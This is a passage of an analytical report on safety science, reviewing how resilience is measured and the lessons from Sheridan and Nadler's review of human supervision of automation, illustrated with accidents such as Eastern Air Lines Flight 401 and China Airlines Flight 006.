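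A few studies came closer to measuring safety. A children's intensive care unit used the scheme to praise good prescribing, and its antibiotic use fell by 6.5%. An acute medical unit discussed a "save of the month" and reported that cardiac arrests fell by more than half. The size of that fall is unclear, because the review gives the earlier rate per 100 and the later one per 1,000. Most of the studies were descriptive, so they cannot show whether the tool caused the change. Sheridan's complaint about methods applies much less now than it did in 2008, but there is still little evidence that the methods prevent harm.

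### Attempts to measure resilience

The complaint about quantification has held up better. Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is a set of questions about the four abilities, and organisations can adapt the questions to their own work. In *Measurement of resilience potential* (2020), Chuang, Ou and colleagues, including Hollnagel, translated the grid into Chinese and tailored it to emergency departments. They tested and revised the questions, but described measuring resilience in such departments as a significant challenge.

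A questionnaire can help a department notice that it responds well but rarely learns. To show that the scores measure resilience, researchers would have to check whether departments with high scores cope better when, say, a bus crash brings in 40 patients at once. Scores are even less certain to measure resilience when people rate themselves. On the Dutch wards, nurses gave their own resilience an average of 3.8 out of 5 and their team's 3.6, but only 32% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and the nurses under the most pressure may have been the least likely to reply.

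Paglioni and colleagues, who still find resilience hard to measure, propose a formula instead. They adapt it from models of machines that break down and undergo repair, and it scores a recovery by how complete and how quick it is:

Resilience = (1 − q) × (1 − recovery time ÷ planned life remaining at the failure)

Here q is the reliability the system has lost once it is running again, relative to a new system's reliability of 1. A system scores 1 if it recovers instantly and fully, and 0 if it does not recover before the end of its planned life.

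Suppose a city's water system fails with ten years of planned life left. Engineers take a year to restore it, and it comes back with a reliability of 0.9, so q is 0.1. The score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If they had needed two years, the score would have been 0.72. The formula lets a planner compare a quick, rough repair with a slow, thorough one, which most definitions of resilience don't allow.

The formula also gives some odd results. If engineers restore the system to perfect condition in a week, the score is about 0.998, even though the city went a week without water. If the same failure happens two weeks before the end of the system's planned life, the score is only 0.5. The formula doesn't include the outage's effects on people, so it cannot replace the consequences in a risk calculation. Paglioni and colleagues also allow q to be negative when a system comes back better than new, which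 would imply a reliability above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

They present the formula as a first step. It covers only recovery, not anticipation or planning, and they have not yet validated it. An analyst using it before a failure would also have to predict how long recovery will take. In the Halden simulator experiment, most teams of analysts misjudged how well reactor crews would recover. Measuring resilience this way would therefore share some of the difficulty with human error probabilities.

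Paglioni and colleagues also warn that resilience and reliability can conflict. Spare components and fast connections help a system recover, but they make it more complex and let faults spread more quickly. Conversely, the researchers argue that engineers designed the Space Shuttle for reliability and left it with more than 3,000 single points of failure and little capacity to adapt. An engineer who measures only one of these qualities may reduce the other without noticing.

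### Risk analysis as preparation for surprise

An organisation can practise for surprises even if it cannot measure its resilience. Epstein, a risk consultant in Tokyo, argues in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* that one way to practise is to carry out a probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) several times. Epstein is concerned with "unexampled events", which include events nobody has imagined, strange combinations of familiar problems, and events that seem too improbable to deserve attention.

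Epstein distrusts the numbers that risk analysts produce. Models of nuclear plants have become too large for anyone to review, and they start almost entirely from known disturbances. Epstein sees the value in building the model, which means choosing the figures, combining them and asking whether they are believable. People who do this repeatedly learn how their plant could fail, and should be better prepared to respond when it fails in a new way.

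Epstein believes resilience engineering is most needed in plants that are already well run. The argument draws on Herb Hecht's research on software, which found that in well-tested programs rare conditions caused a disproportionate share of the failures, and that these failures were more severe than others. Testing had already removed the common faults. By analogy, an accident at a well-run plant is more likely to be serious. If a plant has 99 minor accidents and one serious one, and its managers prevent 90 of the minor ones, the serious share rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, although the number of serious accidents stays the same. But staff who rarely see trouble may mistake the first signs of a serious accident for something minor.

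Epstein therefore wants two cultures in the same organisation. People in one follow checklists and procedures, because without them a manageable problem can get out of control. People in the other experiment with the risk model, question its assumptions and run through scenarios that seem improbable but would do great harm.

Epstein offers this as a personal opinion and reports no test of it. The simulator experiments support it somewhat, since the analysts who described specific ways to go wrong often foresaw what the crews did. If operators at the American plant had helped analyse unusual combinations of failures, they might have trained for the one that its crews failed to handle. They would have learned much less from a probability that an outside consultant calculated.

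Staff can also rehearse without calculating anything. *Resilient health care performance in the real world* describes simulations a team ran before a new children's hospital opened in the United States, to find hidden safety threats and help the staff learn to adapt together. Risk analysis could help staff choose what to rehearse, since no hospital or power plant has time to practise everything.

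Epstein has seen people who follow rules clash with people who improvise in critical situations, and does not know whether the two cultures can coexist. An organisation that wants both would have to decide in advance who may depart from the procedures and when.

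## Risk when people supervise automation

Resilience engineering depends on people who can cope when events don't go as planned. In an automated aircraft or factory, those people spend much of their time supervising a computer, which can leave them poorly prepared to step in. In 2006, two years before Sheridan's article, he and Nadler reviewed failures of this kind for NASA and drew lessons for the next generation of air traffic control.

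They summarised 20 cases involving aircraft, six involving other vehicles, five in industrial plants and seven elsewhere, such as hospitals. Nearly all came from published accounts. One author then judged whether the causes of each failure lay in design, procedures, management or training. The abstract mentions 37 accidents, but the text and table cover 38 failures. The table marks more than one kind of cause for 29 of them.

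Some of the 38 cases, such as a confusing ballot paper in Florida and the remote controls of video recorders, were not accidents. The review also covers the Concorde crash of 2000, although Sheridan and Nadler say automation did not contribute to it.

The review is most useful for showing how failures of automation develop, which two of its cases illustrate well. It cannot show how often automation causes accidents, because nobody counted the flights on which it worked. It also cannot show which cause is most common, because many of the cases come from books about bad design, so design was bound to appear often. A second judge might also have assigned the causes differently, just as the psychologists and controllers differed when they recorded errors in the same work.

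### An unnoticed descent

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 approached Miami from New York with 176 people aboard. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that should have confirmed that the nose gear was locked did not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades, an unlit swamp, while they looked into it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents in the United States, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) gives the following sequence:

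- 11:36 p.m.: The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the cover of the faulty light, and it jammed when he tried to put it back.
- 11:37: The captain sent the second officer below the cockpit to look at the gear. The aircraft dipped and lost 100 feet, which the crew took about 30 seconds to correct.
- 11:39: Engine power began to fall in steps, and the aircraft started to descend.
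- 11:40: A half-second chime sounded because the aircraft was 250 feet too low. Nobody mentioned it.
- 11:41: A controller whose radar showed the aircraft at 900 feet asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back to the airport.
- 11:42: The first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground.

The crash killed 101 people, including two who died of their injuries more than a week later. The NTSB found that nothing on the aircraft had failed before impact except two burnt-out bulbs in the landing gear light.

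The crew had probably set the autopilot to hold the aircraft's altitude. A pilot could cancel this function by pressing on the control wheel with 15 or 20 pounds of force, depending on which of the two autopilots was in use. The autopilot then stayed on but held the angle of the nose instead of the altitude, so reducing the power would make the aircraft sink. An indicator light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels, but no alarm sounded. The captain may have pressed the wheel by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer, though the NTSB could not establish this. It believed one or both pilots then reduced the power deliberately, probably to control the speed.

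The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. Sheridan and Nadler emphasise the autopilot's poor feedback. Both explanations fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies. The airline's training already required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, so repeating that rule would probably have achieved little. Most later autopilots signal when they disconnect, and some keep signalling until a pilot responds.

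The same weakness appeared again about two decades later, when the system controlling the speed of an Airbus A300 disengaged off the coast of Florida. An indicator changed from green to amber, and the light in a button went out. The crew apparently thought the system was still working. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the speed they had set, then stalled.

### A hidden loss of control

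On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles. The Boeing 747 had 274 people aboard and had been in the air for nearly ten hours. The outer right engine stopped responding to the throttle, and about a minute and a half later it lost power altogether.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder on the tail, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it used control surfaces on the wings, turning the control wheel further and further left to keep the aircraft level. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check it. He was watching the airspeed, which was falling.

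According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot stayed on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the uneven thrust began to take effect. By the time the captain disconnected it to lower the nose faster, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It plunged into cloud, and the pilots became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. When the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, the captain saw the horizon, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. He landed at San Francisco with two people seriously injured.

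The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It did so for most of the time, but for roughly the last 20 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, an instrument next to the airspeed indicator showed a steep bank.

Sheridan and Nadler attribute the event partly to fatigue and boredom. The NTSB had considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but decided the evidence did not show that it had impaired the captain. He had been off duty for five hours during the flight and had slept for two of them. The causes in the 2006 table are therefore best treated as informed opinions.

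The engine had also lost power on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew dealt with it and reached their destination, so the engine failure alone does not explain the dive. Accident reviews seldom include such successes.

### Why supervisors miss problems

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and what it is doing. The crew over the Everglades seem to have believed that the autopilot was holding their altitude, and they noticed nothing to the contrary until the last few seconds. Their airline had made this misunderstanding more likely because it did not allow pilots to fly in the mode to which the autopilot had reverted. They therefore had little chance to learn how light a push on the wheel could change the aircraft's path.

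In 1994 a wrong mental model led pilots to work against the autopilot while landing at Nagoya in Japan. They had accidentally set it to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot pushed the control column forward to bring the nose down. In other aircraft this would have disconnected the autopilot, but in this mode it stayed on and kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft became uncontrollable and crashed.

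Analysts can look for such misunderstandings in advance. Sheridan and Nadler mention ATHEANA, a method from the nuclear industry in which analysts describe the situation that operators expect, then look for departures from it that could lead operators to act unsafely. This method brings human reliability analysis closer to the concerns of resilience engineers.

Supervisors also miss problems because they look less often. Sheridan and Nadler describe an experiment that Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2001. Air traffic controllers watched a radar display for aircraft on course to come too close together, while also handing over flights and exchanging messages with pilots. A computer aid predicted these conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. It was highly reliable and helped controllers report conflicts sooner. But in one scenario the aid had no information about a pilot's intention to change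 course, and it gave no warning. Controllers noticed that conflict late or missed it. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than they did in the same scenario without the aid.

The controllers may not have been careless. People gain little by watching a reliable machine when a failure would do little harm. Few householders, for example, monitor their heating. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The pilots of both aircraft were busy with something else.

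This complicates risk calculations that treat the supervisor as an independent safeguard. Suppose a controller working alone misses one conflict in 100, and a computer aid also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, both will miss one conflict in 10,000. But suppose the controller comes to rely on the aid, acts on every conflict it reports, and misses half of the conflicts the aid misses. Both will then miss one conflict in 200. The aid still halves the number of missed conflicts, but the risk is 50 times what an analyst would calculate by assuming independence.

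Sheridan and Nadler suggest that some people also misplace their trust because they are in awe of computers. They borrow an illustration from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering the family £200. The father had not said that he didn't want the money if it meant his son's death.

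The story illustrates the danger of literal obedience better than the danger of awe. Something similar happened at a chemical plant in England. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added a catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. As programmed, the computer kept the flow of water low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component had failed, so an analyst who only combined the probabilities of component failures would have missed the risk.

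The review includes no experiment showing that awe causes accidents. Ordinary reliance on automation is enough to explain several of its cases. For example, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed an electronic map after a damaged cable cut off its satellite signal. The system kept estimating the ship's position without allowing for wind and tide, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket. The officers could have checked the position with other navigation aids, but they had little reason to doubt a display that usually worked.

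### Levels of automation

Designers can change how much a supervisor has to do. Sheridan set out a scale of automation with W. L. Verplank in 1979, and returned to the subject with Raja Parasuraman and C. D. Wickens in 2000. The version in the 2006 review has eight levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer suggests several ways to do the task.
3. The computer selects one way to do it.
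4. The computer carries out its selection if the person approves.
5. The computer carries out its selection unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
6. The computer carries out its selection and then informs the person.
7. The computer carries out its selection and informs the person only if asked.
8. The computer selects and acts, and ignores the person.

Sheridan and Nadler stress that no level of automation guarantees safety. For example, a computer that can start an emergency pump will do nothing at level 4 if the operator is away from the controls. At level 5 it will start the pump anyway, but a busy operator may fail to veto a bad decision in time. The better level depends on whether an unwanted start or a missed one would do more harm.

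A single level of automation may also describe a system poorly. Sheridan argued in 2000 that the right division of work between people and machines differs for gathering information, processing it, deciding and acting. The aid in the 2001 experiment automated the search for conflicts but left the decisions to the controllers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that a special issue of a research journal reconsidered scales of automation levels, and that the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University.

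Sheridan and Nadler recommend moving back towards manual control in unusual situations that the automation cannot handle, but the timing matters. In 1994, ice built up on the wings of an airliner near Chicago. The autopilot countered the aircraft's tendency to turn, and when the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover. As on the China Airlines flight, a person took over when the problem was already severe. A warning that the autopilot was nearing its limit would have given both crews a better chance.

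Sometimes people should not take over from automation. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Lake Constance in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend, but their onboard collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. Too little trust in automation can be as deadly as too much. In a discussion recorded in the Volpe Center's *Automation and the Human* (2012), Sheridan said that people should not be in charge when they have no time to respond or lack the knowledge to manage responsibly.

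### Remedies for error

Sheridan and Nadler list five remedies for human error, starting with what the human factors profession generally considers the most effective:

1. Design the system to prevent errors. Give people immediate, clear feedback, show them which parts of the system are working, and make failures as harmless as possible.
2. Train operators. Correct their mental models, and use simulators to prepare them for emergencies they have not met before. People tend to catch their wrong actions but not their wrong reasoning, so they also need to practise questioning what they think is happening.
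3. Limit the opportunities for error, for instance by requiring two steps to open an aircraft's exit door. This can also slow people down in a crisis.
4. Warn people. If there are too many warnings, however, they learn to ignore them.
5. Tolerate human variability. Decide which behaviour is acceptable, design systems that can withstand likely errors, and look for faults in the system before blaming the nearest operator.

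The ranking is not entirely consistent. Sheridan and Nadler put warnings fourth of five but call them probably the least effective way to achieve safety. The fifth item is a general attitude to error, which should influence the other four.

The two aircraft cases are weaker evidence for putting design above training than they first appear. The China Airlines accident happened even though the captain had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training and his manual told him to adjust the rudder and disconnect the autopilot. But a collection of accidents makes training look less effective than it is, because when training works there is usually no accident to review. The airline's simulator course also did not cover recovery from extreme positions like the one the aircraft entered. A better argument for design is that clear feedback is available on every flight,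 whether or not the crew remember their training.

### Supervisors and resilient organisations

The 2006 review mentions resilience engineering, misprinted as "reliance engineering". Sheridan and Nadler call it a newer approach to human reliability that emphasises how organisations lead people into misunderstanding and error, and they cite the book that Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson published that year. They do not compare resilience engineering with supervisory control. The comparison below, between the supervisor's five tasks and Hollnagel's four abilities, is this report's own.

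| Supervisor's task | Closest ability | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Anticipate | A supervisor plans a job. An organisation also prepares for conditions that may never arise. |
| Teach the computer | None | Organisations train people, but the four abilities do not mention programming machines. |
| Monitor | Monitor | A supervisor watches a machine. An organisation watches for changes in all its work. |
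| Intervene | Respond | A supervisor takes over from a machine. An organisation can also move staff and equipment. |
| Learn | Learn | A supervisor learns mainly from personal experience. An organisation can pool everyone's. |

The two lists overlap most in monitoring, responding and learning. But one describes a person at the controls and the other an organisation, and either the person or the organisation can fail without the other. When the crew over the Everglades stopped watching their altitude, the controller in Miami could still see it. He did not mention the low reading because the radar often showed wrong altitudes for a moment, and the crew had sounded untroubled. The NTSB asked the aviation authorities to consider procedures for controllers to help crews in such cases. Such procedures would strengthen the organisation's monitoring and response without requiring anything new of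 the pilots.

Pilots and airlines also differ in the experience they can learn from. The captain of the China Airlines flight had never had an engine fail in the air, but his airline had two recent examples in the aircraft's logbook and could have used them to prepare the next crew.

Teaching corresponds to none of the four abilities, but an organisation that relies on automation needs to do it well. The English chemical plant could not respond sensibly to the low oil level because its programmers had given the computer one response to every fault. Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Sheridan and Nadler cite, found it ironic that designers try to remove people from a system because people are unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate.

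A supervisor who handles an unforeseen event well has learned something useful to colleagues, but may be reluctant to share it. Sheridan and Nadler found that American air traffic controllers avoided reporting their own and their colleagues' mistakes because the usual response was to find someone to penalise. Sheridan and Nadler wanted managers to accept that errors will happen, and to encourage staff to report them and suggest improvements.
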